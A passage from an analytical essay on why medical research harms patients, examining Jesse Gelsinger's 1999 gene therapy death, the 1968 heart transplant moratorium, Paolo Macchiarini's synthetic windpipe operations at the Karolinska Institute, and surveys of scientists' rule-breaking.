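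The study also needed help from people with no stake in its results. Local physicians, a state health department and a draft board all had to agree that particular men should go without treatment that others were getting. The researchers' wish to finish their work explains why they asked, but not why the others agreed. It is hard to imagine a draft board in 1941 agreeing to leave 256 white men with syphilis untreated so that doctors could dissect them after they died.

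## Jesse Gelsinger and gene therapy, 1999: optimism about a treatment

Optimism about results explains little about the Tuskegee study's later years but much more about the death of Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old from Tucson, Arizona. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) infused a genetically altered virus into his liver. His was the first death that doctors attributed directly to gene therapy, the attempt to treat disease by putting genes into a patient's cells. The trial had passed through the review system that the federal government set up after Tuskegee, so a lack of rules cannot explain his death. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an expert committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and two ethics review boards had all approved the trial.

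### The disorder and the altered virus

Gelsinger had too little ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC), a liver enzyme that helps turn ammonia into urea. The body produces ammonia when it breaks down protein, and without enough OTC the ammonia builds up and poisons the brain. Boys who have no OTC usually fall into a coma within days of birth. Steinbrook writes in *The Gelsinger Case* that only about half of the babies born with the disorder live to the age of five without a liver transplant. Gelsinger had a milder form because some of his cells carried a normal copy of the gene. A low-protein diet and drugs generally controlled it, but in December 1998 he went into a coma and needed a ventilator.

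James Wilson, the director of Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, wanted to use an adenovirus, a relative of the viruses that cause colds, to deliver the missing gene. His team removed genes that the virus needs to multiply and inserted a working OTC gene. The virus would carry this gene into liver cells, which would then make the enzyme. In mice with the disorder, an early version of the virus almost completely corrected the defect for several weeks to a month. Wilson ran the project with Mark Batshaw, a paediatrician who had helped develop the standard drug treatment, and Steven Raper, a surgeon.

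The trial was designed to find a safe dose. The researchers planned six groups of three or four volunteers. The first group received 2 billion virus particles for each kilogram of body weight, and each later group received about three times as much as the one before, up to 600 billion. No volunteer could expect to get better, since the effect would fade and the immune system would probably destroy a second dose. In a trial like this, researchers deliberately raise the dose towards the level that causes harm, so the volunteers' safety depends on somebody noticing the early signs and stopping.

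Gelsinger was the eighteenth volunteer and the second to receive the highest dose. About 18 hours after the infusion, he became confused and jaundiced. His blood began to clot throughout his body, his organs failed, and he died 98 hours after receiving the virus. The autopsy and later tests suggested a severe immune reaction to the virus.

### Why the researchers enrolled adults

The researchers first considered testing the virus on dying newborns. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at Penn, advised them to enrol stable adults instead. The parents of a dying baby are in no position to refuse, and doctors might not be able to tell whether the virus or the disease had harmed the baby. According to Wilson, families of affected children and outside specialists gave the same advice.

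Some members of the NIH committee disagreed when they considered the trial in December 1995. One reviewer thought it more acceptable to treat children whose lives were in danger, because they at least had something to gain. The committee approved the plan by 12 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions. Caplan belonged to Wilson's department, which made his advice look less independent. However, The Pennsylvania Gazette reports that he rejected press accounts that the gene therapy laboratory controlled ethicists.

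Caplan's argument was sound regardless of who employed him, but it made honest disclosure more important. An adult who was managing his illness could die in the trial and could not expect any medical benefit from it, so little besides his informed consent could justify the risk. Wilson (2009), in *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, writes that he has since questioned the decision to enrol adults, but notes that enrolling sicker and younger patients would have raised other ethical problems.

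### The liver reactions

The trial's protocol required the researchers to halt the study if a single volunteer had a toxic reaction of Grade III or worse. On 25 June 1998 one volunteer had such a reaction. A liver enzyme that leaks into the blood when liver cells are damaged rose to almost eight times the upper limit of normal, according to the FDA's *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). The FDA had counted Grade III liver reactions in all four members of the fourth dose group in an earlier letter, the *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000).

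The researchers told the FDA about reactions in this group and found explanations for some of them in the volunteers' medical histories. In January 1999 Wilson wrote that he would no longer enrol people who had injected drugs or who took certain epilepsy medicines. The FDA conceded in its 2000 letter that it had allowed another volunteer after each of several reports. It had therefore helped turn a stopping rule into a case-by-case negotiation. But it complained that the researchers then moved to the fifth dose without discussing the results with the agency, although they had promised volunteers in the consent form that they would.

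A damaged liver may well react more strongly, so each explanation was reasonable on its own. Together, the explanations had the effect Vaughan described at NASA, because the researchers attributed each reaction to the particular patient and raised the dose again.

They also withheld the reactions from Penn's review board. In August 1998 Wilson reported "no significant treatment-related" toxicities, with a table that covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion and so missed later peaks. On 9 August 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote that "all participants have remained well". Wilson could have believed this, since the abnormal results were temporary. But the protocol classed Grade III reactions as "significant", so by the team's own definition the statements were false. Optimism might explain why he was not alarmed, but he should still have reported the results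 to the board.

### The monkeys and the margin of safety

Before the trial, the team had given very high doses of the first version of the virus to rhesus monkeys. At the highest dose, the animals developed severe liver damage and a clotting disorder, and died or were so ill that the researchers put them down. The team reported this to the authorities and switched to a third version, which was much less toxic in mice. The team set the highest human dose at one-seventeenth of the dose that had poisoned the monkeys. Wilson writes that the team believed this gave a 100- to 1,000-fold safety margin.

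The lower dose accounted for only a factor of 17. The rest of the margin, a factor of about 6 to 60, depended on the belief that the new version would be that much safer in people. Baboons that received the trial's highest dose had only minor, temporary abnormalities, which gave some support to this belief. But Wilson now suspects that proteins in the virus's outer shell set off Gelsinger's immune reaction. The team had made the virus safer by changing its genes, which apparently did nothing to prevent that reaction.

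A second warning came in October 1998, from experiments for a separate trial against liver cancer. The team gave monkeys the different versions of the virus at the dose that had been lethal before. The monkeys given the two older versions died or had to be put down. Those given the version in Gelsinger's trial survived, but with low platelet counts and small bleeds in the skin. The FDA recorded signs of the clotting disorder in one of them within two days.

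The team discussed these results, concluded that they added nothing new, and planned to include them in the next annual report. Three weeks after infusing that monkey, the researchers infused another volunteer. The FDA learned of the results only after Gelsinger died. The survivors' results suggested that the new version was safer than the old ones but could cause the same disorder, which Gelsinger later developed. The team acted only on the evidence that the new version was safer.

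### Gelsinger's ammonia level

Volunteers needed an ammonia level below 70 micromoles per litre to enter the trial; the normal range is 15 to 35. The researchers had raised the limit from 50 without including the change in their list of amendments. The FDA's notices don't name the volunteers, but from Wilson's account, one of them must be Gelsinger. His level was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before.

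Wilson says that ammonia fluctuates widely in this disorder, that Gelsinger's level moved around the limit, and that the doctors thought the difference medically unimportant. He concedes that the protocol did not allow for such judgements. The enrolment broke another agreement. In December 1996 the FDA had asked that each group include no more than one man, and that he go third, because men with the disorder might be more fragile. Wilson promised in a memorandum to change the protocol, but Gelsinger went second.

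In *Institute for Human Gene Therapy's Response to FDA* (University of Pennsylvania Almanac, 2000), the institute argued that no evidence linked Gelsinger's ammonia level or sex to his death, and that the FDA had not claimed otherwise. This is consistent with the autopsy. But if the doctors had applied the ammonia limit, they would not have infused him that day. The dispute is better evidence of how the team treated its own safety rules than of what caused his death.

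### What the consent form left out

The consent form warned volunteers that they might develop liver inflammation, which could be "life-threatening" and might require a transplant. It gave the risk of serious complications from a liver biopsy as 1 in 10,000. It did not mention that monkeys had died, that earlier volunteers had had Grade III liver reactions, or that most volunteers had suffered chills, nausea and vomiting. The FDA had also asked that the form tell volunteers not to donate blood, sperm or eggs. Wilson confirmed in writing in October 1996 that he had added this instruction, but it never appeared in the form submitted to the review boards.

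In 2001 Wilson acknowledged to the FDA that the form should have included this information. Gelsinger's father, Paul, wrote in *Seeking justice for my son* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2009) that nobody had told him or Jesse about the monkeys. Even someone who accepts a general risk of death can want to know that animals have already died, because the deaths help him judge how large the risk is.

### The settlement and Wilson's account

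The FDA shut down the institute's trials in January 2000 and later began proceedings to bar Wilson from research with experimental drugs. Gelsinger's family sued that September and settled privately in November. The government's own case ended in February 2005 with civil settlements, which the U.S. Attorney's Office described in *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death* (2005). The government alleged that the toxic reactions should have ended the study, and that the researchers had misrepresented them to the FDA, the NIH and the review boards. Penn paid $517,496, and Batshaw's employer, the Children's National Medical Center in Washington, paid $514,622. Wilson could not sponsor an FDA-regulated trial for five years, and Batshaw and Raper accepted three years of lesser restrictions. None of them admitted the allegations, and no court ruled on them.

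The settlement also required Wilson to write about the lessons of the trial, so his 2009 article was partly a condition of his return to clinical research. Some of it nevertheless goes against his interest. He writes that a number of the allegations "had merit" and that the rule-breaking was inexcusable, but he insists that nobody meant to mislead.

Much of his explanation concerns staffing. Some nurses oversaw three gene therapy trials at once, and a quality-control group of at most seven people handled as many as seven programmes. Overwork is a good explanation for the missed blood tests and missing records that the FDA found, but not for the decision about the monkeys, which the team discussed at a meeting and recorded in the minutes. Wilson suspects that deciding as a group made each member feel less responsible.

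### Genovo and the money

In 1992 Wilson helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his gene therapy discoveries. According to Steinbrook, by 1999 Genovo was paying his institute more than $4 million a year. Wilson and his immediate family held 30 per cent of the company in non-voting shares, and Penn held 3.2 per cent. When another company agreed to buy Genovo in August 2000, Wilson was due stock worth about $13.5 million and Penn stock worth about $1.4 million. That stock then fell sharply in price, so both may have received much less.

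In 1995, Penn's conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could assure the university that his stake in Genovo would not affect his decisions. The draft minutes also recorded a question, missing from the final version, about how he and Penn could avoid liability if a patient died. The committee let him keep his shares but required that they carry no votes, and barred him from Genovo's scientific advisory board. Penn also did not let him recruit or treat volunteers. The consent form disclosed in one sentence, without giving amounts, that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had a financial interest in a successful outcome.

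This evidence proves that Wilson had a financial motive, but not that it changed any decision. He denied that it had, arguing that he had planned the research before Genovo had funding and that the disease was too rare to interest investors much. He also writes that Genovo gave the trial no direct support, but Steinbrook lists both the company and the NIH as major funders of the research. The rarity of the disease is a weak defence, since Wilson concedes that success in this trial could have raised the value of most gene therapy companies. By 2009 he had decided that he could not rule out financial influence.

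Wilson's financial stake in Genovo and his optimism are hard to separate because both favored continuing the trial. But a death could have ruined the company as well as the trial, so anyone who expected one had a financial reason to stop. Continuing made commercial sense only to someone who already thought the virus was safe. The stake may have strengthened Wilson's confidence, but it could hardly have led him to continue without it.

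There is also evidence of his confidence from before the trial. *Lay blame where it belongs* (2000), an editorial in Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian, reports that he arrived in 1993 promising "to revolutionize medicine as we know it today". A new director may say such things to impress donors, but he had no one to impress when he chose a dose, so the safety margin is better evidence. He also had reason to be more careful. In December 1995, the month the NIH committee approved the trial, an NIH panel chaired by Orkin and Motulsky warned of significant problems "in all basic aspects of gene therapy".

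### Could the team have foreseen the death?

Penn said nobody could have foreseen Gelsinger's death from the science of the time. The volunteer before him, a 19-year-old woman, had received the same dose relative to her weight and had only a fever, flu-like symptoms and some temporarily abnormal test results. Monkeys given a dose like his had only minor liver trouble. Tests ruled out contamination of the virus he received, and ten years later Wilson still could not say why Gelsinger had reacted so differently.

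This defence holds for the exact reaction and its speed. It is weaker for the general danger, because the team had seen a clotting disorder in monkeys and liver reactions in people, and knew it was approaching a harmful dose without knowing where the harm began. In 2003 the researchers concluded that the toxicity of such viruses rises steeply with dose and varies greatly between people, so one volunteer tolerating the top dose was weak evidence that the next would. If the researchers had halted the trial after the first serious liver reaction, as they had committed to do, they might have resumed it later and still lost a patient, but they would have had to justify resuming to people outside the team.

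### How medical teams sustain hope

In *The Courage to Fail* (1974), a study of organ transplants and kidney dialysis, the American sociologist Renée Fox and the historian of science Judith Swazey described teams that expected many of their first patients to die. The doctors admired persistence despite these deaths and treated each death as a lesson for the next operation. They became close to their patients, who often saw themselves as partners in the research. Because the doctors were both treating a patient and testing a procedure on him, they could think of an operation as treatment when they offered it and as an experiment when it failed. Fox had earlier watched doctors on a Boston research ward cope with uncertainty by joking and betting on results.

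These habits help people do necessary work that would otherwise be unbearable. They also make bad news easier to absorb, because a team that expects setbacks can see almost any setback as a step toward eventual success. Wilson describes his own field similarly. He writes that scientists pursue a technology "with zeal" to get past obstacles in the laboratory, and that their belief in it may prevent them from describing its limits fairly to a volunteer.

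Most of the patients Fox and Swazey wrote about were dying, however, so a transplant surgeon could tell himself that his patient had little to lose. Wilson hoped to help children with fatal disorders, but the volunteers who took the risk at Penn were adults who could live without the treatment.

The Penn team knew that hope could distort consent. It left the consent process to Raper, excluding Wilson because he had invented some of the technology and Batshaw because he might also be a volunteer's doctor. Even so, Paul Gelsinger said that conversations with Batshaw had convinced him the treatment was working. He defended the researchers for months, until he learned at an NIH meeting in December 1999 that "there was never any efficacy in humans".

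His mistake was close to what the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues named the therapeutic misconception in 1982. People with this misconception mistake research for treatment and assume that the doctors will choose what is best for them personally, when the researchers are following a plan designed to produce knowledge. Appelbaum's group found it among psychiatric patients in studies that assigned drugs by chance, who believed that doctors would pick the drug that suited them. Jesse Gelsinger seems to have understood the purpose of his trial better than those patients understood theirs. He told his father that the worst outcome would be to die and perhaps help doctors save sick babies, but nobody had given him the facts he needed to judge how likely that outcome was.

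### The heart transplants of 1968

Surgeons had been similarly optimistic about heart transplants thirty years earlier, but most of them stopped performing the operation. In December 1967 Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town, and his patient, Louis Washkansky, lived for 18 days. Surgeons around the world transplanted about 100 more hearts in 1968. Only about a third of the patients lived longer than three months. The immune system attacked the new heart, and the drugs that suppressed the attack made patients vulnerable to fatal infections. By 1971 about 170 people had received a new heart, and roughly 145 of them had died.

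No government ordered a halt, but the number of operations fell to fewer than 20 in 1970. Fox and Swazey called this a clinical moratorium, a suspension of an experimental procedure because its results are too poor to justify using it on more patients. They argued that much of the pressure to stop came from colleagues and from the surgeons' own doubts.

The transplant surgeons were not obviously more modest than the gene therapists, but nobody could explain away the surgeons' results for long. Newspapers reported how many days each famous patient lived, and every transplant team knew how the others were doing. At Penn, the signs of danger were easier to explain away because they were laboratory values that returned to normal.

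Gene therapy researchers also had no shared count of their failures. After Gelsinger's death, the NIH received nearly 700 reports of serious harm to patients in gene therapy trials, including some about earlier deaths. Steinbrook describes a trial in patients with terminal cancer at another medical centre that had stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants died. The NIH had not known this. Most of these patients were probably dying of their diseases, but nobody could check without the reports.

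The heart transplant surgeons were slow to stop even though their patients' deaths were public, and they operated on about 100 people before the numbers fell. They paused partly out of restraint, but also because hearts were scarce, the law on when a donor counted as dead was unsettled, and cardiologists became reluctant to refer patients. A surgeon at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm later kept implanting artificial windpipes even after one of his first patients had died.

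A few teams continued, including Norman Shumway's group at Stanford University, which operated on small numbers of carefully chosen patients while it studied how to detect and treat rejection. About a fifth of its patients survived for a year in 1968, and about two-thirds did by the late 1970s. Most other hospitals waited until the 1980s, when a better drug against rejection became available.

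## Paolo Macchiarini at the Karolinska Institute, 2010–2023

The Karolinska Institute and the Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm jointly hired the Italian surgeon Paolo Macchiarini in 2010, and he went on to implant artificial windpipes in three patients there. The institute is a medical university whose professors choose the winners of the Nobel Prize in Medicine. Its leaders recruited him despite alarming references, kept him on after the hospital had stopped his operations, and in 2015 cleared him of misconduct that their own outside investigator had found. All three patients died, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to prison for assaulting them.

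Macchiarini misled many people, so his case strongly supports the explanation that a few dishonest individuals cause the harm. The record of what his employers knew is also unusually full, because the hospital and the institute each commissioned an outside inquiry in 2016.

### What the plastic windpipe was meant to do

Surgeons have few good options when cancer or an injury destroys much of the windpipe. In Barcelona in 2008, Macchiarini and his colleagues gave a patient a dead donor's windpipe, treated with the patient's own stem cells, and reported success. In Stockholm he used a synthetic tube instead. His team coated it with cells from the patient's bone marrow and used drugs to stimulate growth. The cells were supposed to grow into the tube and form a windpipe made partly of living tissue.

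The method provided no blood supply. Living tissue needs blood for oxygen, and a plastic tube has no vessels for a surgeon to connect. The Belgian surgeon Pierre Delaere had raised this problem in *The Lancet* in 2009, in response to the Barcelona operation. As *Philosophy of Science Can Prevent Manslaughter* explains, he pointed out that nobody had ever seen so much tissue regenerate without a blood supply, in experiments or in patients. His objection applied even more strongly to plastic, which had no tissue of its own. If the cells died, the patient would have a foreign tube in his chest that could never heal into place.

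Experiments on animals had given mixed results. Kjell Asplund, chairman of the Swedish Council on Medical Ethics, reviewed them when he led the hospital's inquiry. Region Stockholm's *The Macchiarini case* (2016) summarises his findings. Macchiarini's team had reported partial success in transplanting windpipes from one pig to another. Other teams had grown windpipe lining on synthetic tubes, but the tubes were made of a different material from Macchiarini's, and the animals' survival varied widely. There were no results from living animals for his combination of material, cells and drugs. Asplund concluded that it was too early even for a scientific study on people. Macchiarini also used three materials in four transplants, which Asplund took as a sign that too little was known about any of them.

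### The patients

The first patient was a 36-year-old man whom doctors in Iceland had treated for a rare cancer of the windpipe. American specialists thought nothing more could be done and proposed palliative care. Macchiarini operated in June 2011, in a clinic without a heart-lung machine, which put the man's life at risk. The patient went home after about four weeks, but in November 2011 his doctors sent him back to Stockholm because his airway symptoms were getting worse. He finished his doctorate in 2012 but repeatedly returned to the hospital with infections until he died in January 2014. The autopsy found that the synthetic windpipe had come loose and that no cancer remained.

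The second patient, a 30-year-old American with a similar cancer, asked for a transplant after hearing about the first one. Macchiarini operated on him in November 2011. That same month, the first patient's doctors sent him back, and *The Lancet* published Macchiarini's account of the first operation. The second patient died suddenly in March 2012. *Kirurg döms för misshandel efter att ha genomfört transplantationer av syntetiska luftstrupar* (Wahlberg, 2023), an analysis of the later court judgments, reports massive bleeding from the lungs and a cardiac arrest. The cause of his death remains uncertain because apparently nobody performed an autopsy, and the surgeons had left some of the cancer behind.

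The third patient was a 22-year-old Turkish woman who did not have cancer. An operation in 2011 to stop her hands sweating had badly injured her windpipe. In July 2012 Macchiarini removed her right lung, and about two weeks later he implanted a synthetic windpipe. It began to collapse, so he implanted another in July 2013. Surgeons later had to remove her oesophagus. According to Wahlberg, she spent more than three years in intensive care and had 200 surgical procedures. American surgeons gave her a donor's windpipe, lung and oesophagus in 2016, and she died in March 2017.

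The hospital defended the operations as attempts to save people who had no other treatment left. Asplund found that none of the three had been in immediate danger of dying, although cancer would very probably have killed the two men eventually and infections threatened the woman. Wahlberg, who teaches medical law at Lund University, adds that an untested operation can deprive even a dying patient of time he could have spent in palliative care.

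Macchiarini also implanted synthetic windpipes in other countries, including Russia, where his department at the institute had approved his work in Krasnodar as an outside activity. BBC's *Paolo Macchiarini* counted nine patients by September 2016, seven of whom had died. That makes six patients outside Stockholm. Five of them had died, and the sixth had had the tube replaced with a donor's windpipe. The Local's *Sweden jails disgraced Italian star surgeon Paolo Macchiarini* (2023) gives a total of eight transplants. A Swedish expert group that examined his papers in 2017 made no finding on whether the implants had caused the deaths. But it concluded that none of the transplants had become functional, according to The Scientist's *Swedish Ethics Review Board*.

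### Hired against advice

Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court, led the inquiry into the institute. Heckscher, Carlberg and Gahmberg (2016), in *Karolinska Institutet and the Macchiarini case*, trace the appointment to Harriet Wallberg-Henriksson, then the institute's vice-chancellor, or head. She started the recruitment in the autumn of 2009 and dealt with Macchiarini herself. The institute learned from his references that he had been blocked from a professorship in Italy, that people doubted his research and that his CV contained falsehoods. Nobody put these warnings in his file or passed them on to the recruitment committee. The vice-chancellor saw a general summary and did not ask for more. The head of the department that would employ him thought the decision had already been made.

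Heckscher told Science|Business that he had "never seen such negative references" (*Karolinska sharply criticised in enquiry into Macchiarini misconduct case*). His inquiry concluded that the institute should have investigated the references before hiring Macchiarini. It did not conclude that the institute was wrong to hire him, since bad references can be unfair.

The hospital asked for its own references very late. Macchiarini's former colleagues criticised his judgement in selecting patients for surgery, which would matter most in Stockholm. But the surgeons there had watched him perform a test operation and were impressed by his technique. Asplund found that the hospital had suppressed the warnings, partly under pressure from the institute.

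The institute and the hospital wanted to build a centre for advanced airway surgery, and Macchiarini was already famous for the Barcelona transplant. People at both expected him to start transplanting windpipes soon after he arrived. They also hoped that regenerative medicine, the attempt to grow replacement tissue, would succeed as a field, much as the Penn researchers had hoped gene therapy would. Asplund thought that once Macchiarini looked like a success, colleagues hurried to join him without asking critical questions.

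### Why no ethics board reviewed the operations

Swedish law required an ethics review board to approve research on people. The hospital said the operations did not need this approval because they were treatment, given to severely ill patients on humanitarian grounds. The institute agreed that they were not research. But Heckscher and colleagues found that the institute cited the transplants as research successes when it reported how it had used research funding.

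Experimental treatment can produce publishable results without being research, so the two statements do not strictly contradict each other. But Asplund judged that these operations were research under Swedish law and that a board would very probably have rejected them, so a lack of rules cannot explain why they went ahead. Staff had consulted the authorities informally about permits, mostly by telephone, but never obtained permission from the Medical Products Agency either.

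Ethics review might also have protected the patients' right to refuse. Asplund found a signed consent form only for the first patient, and judged that its wording made it impossible for the patient to understand or decline the procedure. None of the three patients had a chance to discuss the decision with an independent expert. Norstedts Juridik's *Samtyckte inte till Macchiarinioperation* reports that an appeal court later awarded damages to another man Macchiarini had operated on in 2011, because the medical records did not show that he had consented.

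Specialists at the hospital met to discuss the first two patients but did not talk about the scientific evidence or the likely risks. They held no such meeting before either of the third patient's transplants. By August 2012 the second patient had died, and the first was being treated for complications at the same hospital. Asplund concluded that before the later operations the doctors had either gathered too little information about the first patient or paid too little attention to what they had.

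### The hospital stops, the institute renews

In 2013 the head of thoracic surgery realized how badly the three patients had done and stopped Macchiarini from operating. The ear, nose and throat department still wanted to keep him, but the hospital's director ended his employment that November, despite pressure from the institute to extend it.

The institute renewed his visiting professorship the same year. It knew about the hospital's objections and about legal action against him in Italy, but did not evaluate his work. According to Heckscher and colleagues, his department asked him to describe the work himself, had his description translated and used it in the proposal to the recruitment committee.

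The hospital and the institute both assessed Macchiarini in the same year and reached opposite decisions. Asplund attributes the difference partly to what their leaders wanted. The institute was relying on star recruits, while the hospital's management wanted steady improvement and a reputation for safe care, so it had less to lose by letting him go. But distance from the patients may have mattered as much as prestige. The hospital was legally responsible for the operations and its doctors saw the patients, while the institute's leaders dealt mostly with publications and reports.

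### The four doctors

In 2014 four doctors at the hospital, Matthias Corbascio, Thomas Fux, Karl-Henrik Grinnemo and Oscar Simonson, filed two complaints with the institute. They had compared Macchiarini's papers with the patients' medical records, and they accused him of overstating how well the patients were and how well the implants worked. The institute's timeline, *The Macchiarini case*, says the complaints covered seven papers and that three of the doctors had co-authored some of them.

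Delaere had complained to the institute that June. Its ethics committee replied that he was raising questions of scientific theory, not of research ethics. But the ethics of implanting the tube depended on the theory, because the tube would work only if tissue could grow without a blood supply.

The first response to the four doctors was to ask whether they had broken the law by opening the patients' records. Asplund called this unfortunate and wrote that employees could see it as punishment for reporting wrongdoing. Privacy law matters, but the doctors could hardly have shown that the papers were wrong without the records. Asplund also found a culture of silence at the hospital, where people were careful about criticising their superiors because they feared for their positions.

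In November 2014 the institute asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired professor at Uppsala University, to examine the doctors' complaints. On 13 May 2015 he found Macchiarini guilty of misconduct. *Karolinska surgeon found guilty of misconduct* (Research Professional News, 2015) quotes Gerdin's phrase "systematic misrepresentation". The Swedish Research Council stopped Macchiarini's funding in June.

In August Anders Hamsten, who had succeeded Wallberg-Henriksson as vice-chancellor, cleared Macchiarini of misconduct but conceded that his research had fallen below the institute's standards. Hamsten relied on new material that Macchiarini and his co-authors had submitted in their defence, but did not ask Gerdin to assess it. Heckscher and colleagues considered the decision poorly justified, especially on the most serious allegation. Gerdin reviewed the new material on his own initiative and told Hamsten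 in December that he stood by his finding.

By then the institute had given Macchiarini another year, as a researcher. Heckscher's inquiry found this reasonable in the circumstances, since Macchiarini had been cleared and every expert had ranked him first for a possible permanent professorship. Hamsten's decision to clear him had given the next officials a respectable reason to keep him.

In January 2016, *Vanity Fair* published an article accusing Macchiarini of lying on his CV, and Swedish Television broadcast *The Experiments*, a three-part documentary that showed how his patients had suffered. Hamsten resigned in February, and the institute dismissed Macchiarini in March. The dean of research and the chairman of the institute's board also resigned over the case that year.

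In June 2018 a new head of the institute found seven researchers responsible for misconduct in six of the papers and asked the journals to retract them. One of the seven was Grinnemo, who had co-authored the 2011 *Lancet* article before he complained about Macchiarini's work. The people who can compare a paper with the patients' records are often its co-authors, and a ruling like this gives them a reason to keep quiet, though there is a case for holding all authors responsible for what they sign.

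### What Macchiarini hid

Macchiarini's CV contained falsehoods, and his papers made the patients seem healthier than they were. The Barcelona operation that made him famous was also misreported. In September 2023 Sweden's national misconduct board found him and two others guilty of misconduct over the five-year follow-up, and *The Lancet* retracted two articles about the transplant the next month. Other journals retracted an article on rat oesophaguses in 2017 and one on synthetic materials in January 2024. The institute's leaders could not have known all this in 2010, but they had the references, and Delaere had published his doubts.

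Asplund thought Macchiarini's favourable account of the first patient might explain why nobody questioned the next two operations. This explains why the second patient, who knew about the first only from a distance, sought a transplant better than it explains the silence of the doctors in Stockholm, who had the first patient in their own hospital. The four doctors uncovered the discrepancies by reading records the hospital already had.

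The criminal case concerned only Macchiarini. Prosecutors closed an investigation in 2017 because they could not prove that other treatment would probably have kept the patients alive or spared them such severe complications. They reopened the case the next year and charged him with assault, which did not require proof that he had caused the deaths. In 2022 a district court acquitted him of assaulting the first two patients because it found that he had acted in an emergency. It convicted him of causing bodily harm to the third and gave him a suspended sentence.

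The Svea Court of Appeal (2023) found him guilty of three counts of gross assault and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison. It accepted that he had hoped the method would work, but found that he had realised the operations might injure the patients and make them suffer, and had been indifferent to whether they did. According to Wahlberg, the judges reasoned that an experienced surgeon who knew the method was untested must have seen the risk. They inferred his indifference partly from his own interest in the operations, his misleading statements about the evidence and the time he had to consider alternatives. They also held that his colleagues' participation did not excuse him. Macchiarini denied any crime, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

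Wahlberg asks what indifference means when the surgeon and the patient both want the operation to succeed. The court answered that a person can want success and still not care enough about what failure would do to someone else. According to the judgment, Macchiarini saw the danger and stayed hopeful, whereas optimism usually explains how a researcher misses a danger.

### What his protectors stood to gain

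A successful operation could bring Macchiarini the ordinary rewards of science on a large scale: papers, grants, fame and perhaps a permanent chair. The leaders who protected him gained a reputation for hiring the surgeon who had performed a world first. Heckscher's inquiry suggested that a "growing fixation on excellence" might have influenced events. Once the leaders had ignored Macchiarini's references, finding him guilty would also have meant admitting their own serious mistake.

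The Swedish rules made this worse by giving the head of a university the job of investigating alleged misconduct by its staff. Heckscher and colleagues found that both vice-chancellors had actively helped prepare decisions to extend Macchiarini's contract and had made clear that they wanted him to have a permanent professorship. Hamsten was therefore judging complaints against a man whose career he had openly supported. The rules also directed universities to turn to a national review board, but the institute did not do so in any of the six misconduct cases against Macchiarini that the inquiry examined.

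No leader is known to have written that the institute should protect Macchiarini to save its reputation, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Carelessness is a serious alternative explanation, because the inquiry found that the institute was casual about rules in general, leaving official emails unregistered and research data poorly archived. But carelessness should produce errors against Macchiarini as well as in his favor, and most of the important ones here helped him, including the missing references, the self-written evaluation and the failure to let Gerdin respond. In at least one exception, the institute did not show him a complaint for about six months.

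Concern for prestige could also explain the events of early 2016. Gerdin had reported the misconduct eight months before the documentary, but the institute had cleared Macchiarini. Once the public had seen the patients, defending him damaged the institute's reputation, and it dismissed him within two months. The publicity had also brought new evidence. When Hamsten resigned, he said the institute had received information that raised questions about the data behind some of the papers, and that it would investigate them again.

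## What surveys and experiments show

Social scientists have studied the effects of pressure by asking researchers about their own conduct, comparing published cases of wrongdoing, and putting volunteers, mostly students, under pressure to see what they would do. They rely on these weaker methods because notorious cases like Macchiarini's can't show how much pressure adds to the risk of harm, and no ethics review board would let anyone put randomly chosen laboratories under heavy pressure to measure the harm to patients.

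### Barber's survey of 350 researchers

The American sociologist Bernard Barber and three colleagues carried out an early large study, *Research on Human Subjects* (Barber, Lally and colleagues, 1973). It covered a nationally representative sample of biomedical institutions and 350 researchers who used human subjects. The researchers answered questions about their own work and judged imaginary proposals, one of them much like the thymus operations on Beecher's list. A significant minority were "permissive", meaning that they would accept weaker consent or a worse balance of risk and benefit. Permissive researchers were more likely than strict ones to be "relative failures" as scientists, typically people who had published many papers that others rarely cited.

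Glaser (1964), in *Comparative Failure in Science*, argued that science emphasizes recognition so heavily that some scientists are always troubled by a feeling of failure. A researcher who has worked hard and gone unnoticed has more to gain from a striking result than a colleague with a secure reputation, and may also have more to lose. *Fostering Integrity in Research* (2017), a report from the National Academies, the main US scientific advisory body, applies the psychological finding that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. By this reasoning, researchers who are about to lose a post or a grant should be more willing to break rules than those trying to advance.

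Barber's result supports the career explanation, but cause and effect are uncertain. Carelessness, rather than frustrated ambition, might lead an investigator both to write papers nobody cites and to protect subjects badly. Approving an imaginary proposal is also easier than carrying it out on a child.

Barber and colleagues also found that medical schools taught far more science than research ethics, and that their review committees did not perform especially well. Poor training could explain why so many researchers were permissive, but it explains less well why the little-cited ones were more permissive than the rest, since both groups had probably learned equally little about ethics.

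The finding doesn't fit the famous cases well. James Wilson and Macchiarini were leaders in their fields when their patients died. Successful scientists may face a different pressure, because they have a reputation and an institution's investment to defend. Or reporters may take more interest when a famous scientist hurts somebody.

### What scientists admit to

In *Scientists Behaving Badly* (2005), Brian Martinson, Melissa Anderson and Raymond de Vries reported an anonymous survey that asked US scientists funded by the National Institutes of Health about 16 kinds of misbehaviour. *Promoting Virtue or Punishing Fraud* explains that the list came from focus groups in which scientists at leading universities described what worried them most.

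Two of the survey's items concerned the rules that protect human subjects. Of the 3,247 scientists who replied, 0.3 per cent, or about ten people, said they had ignored major requirements in the previous three years, and 7.6 per cent, or nearly 250, said they had got round minor ones. The respondents decided for themselves what counted as minor. The doctors who infused Jesse Gelsinger thought his high ammonia level medically unimportant, so they might well have considered their own breach minor.

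These figures are probably too low for research on people, because many of the respondents would have worked only with animals, cells or data. About half of the scientists who received the survey did not answer, and those who had broken the most rules had the strongest reason not to. A larger share of mid-career scientists than early-career ones admitted to evading minor requirements (9 per cent against 6), which doesn't fit the idea that insecure beginners are the main problem, though mid-career scientists may have had more opportunities because they had run more studies.

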